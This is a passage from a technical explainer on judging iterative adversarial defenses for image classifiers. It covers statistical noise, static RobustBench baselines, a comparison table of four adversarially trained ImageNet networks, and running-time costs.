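The team can't yet conclude that the loop does harm. The defense faced more attacks than the static network did, so the team should try every attack and saved perturbation on the static network too. The difference is also only 20 images. If 110 images are correct only without the loop and 90 only with it, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(110 + 90), or 14 images.

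If the worst case had instead been 65%, the team would have to explain a five-point gain. If the same weights scored 63% with the loop switched off, and the full defense scored 63.5% against an attacker who knows the random draws, then about three points would come from training, half a point from the iterations and one and a half from keeping the draws secret. A stronger attack on any of the three versions could change this split.

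### The best static networks, and the time a loop takes

A gain over a weak static network is of little practical use if a better static network is available. The best static model on RobustBench reaches 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 4/255, the best static model reaches 62.12% and classifies 78.80% of clean images correctly. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) obtained both results in *MeanSparse* by suppressing small variations of features around their mean in adversarially trained networks.

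This raised the records from 73.71% and 59.56%. Suppressing small variations could also make gradients less useful, so the older records are the more cautious standard. However, Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so better static networks may exist.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four static ImageNet classifiers with human judgments. All four were adversarially trained at 4/255, and their accuracies were measured on the same 1,000 images.

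| Network | Weights | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The Swin-L network appears to be the one that held the 59.56% record before Amini and colleagues modified it. If so, the choice of test images alone changed its score by almost three points, a difference as large as many of the gains that designers report for iterative defenses. Researchers should test the defense and its static control on the same images.

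A comparison should also include running time, which the number of passes through the network indicates only roughly. In tests by Croce and colleagues, closed-loop control needed nine forward and backward passes and took 59 times as long as its static network, while HD needed 41 and took 46 times as long. Running time also depends on the hardware and on how well the code is optimized, so a careful comparison reports both the time and the number of passes.

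A defender with spare computing time could run a larger static network instead of adding iterations. Swin-L has 4.4 times as many weights as ResNet-101 and is 20 points more accurate under attack, although ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule. In the tests of SODEF, switching to the larger static network, which was also trained with a newer method, raised robust accuracy by more than 12 points, while adding SODEF to either network slightly lowered it.
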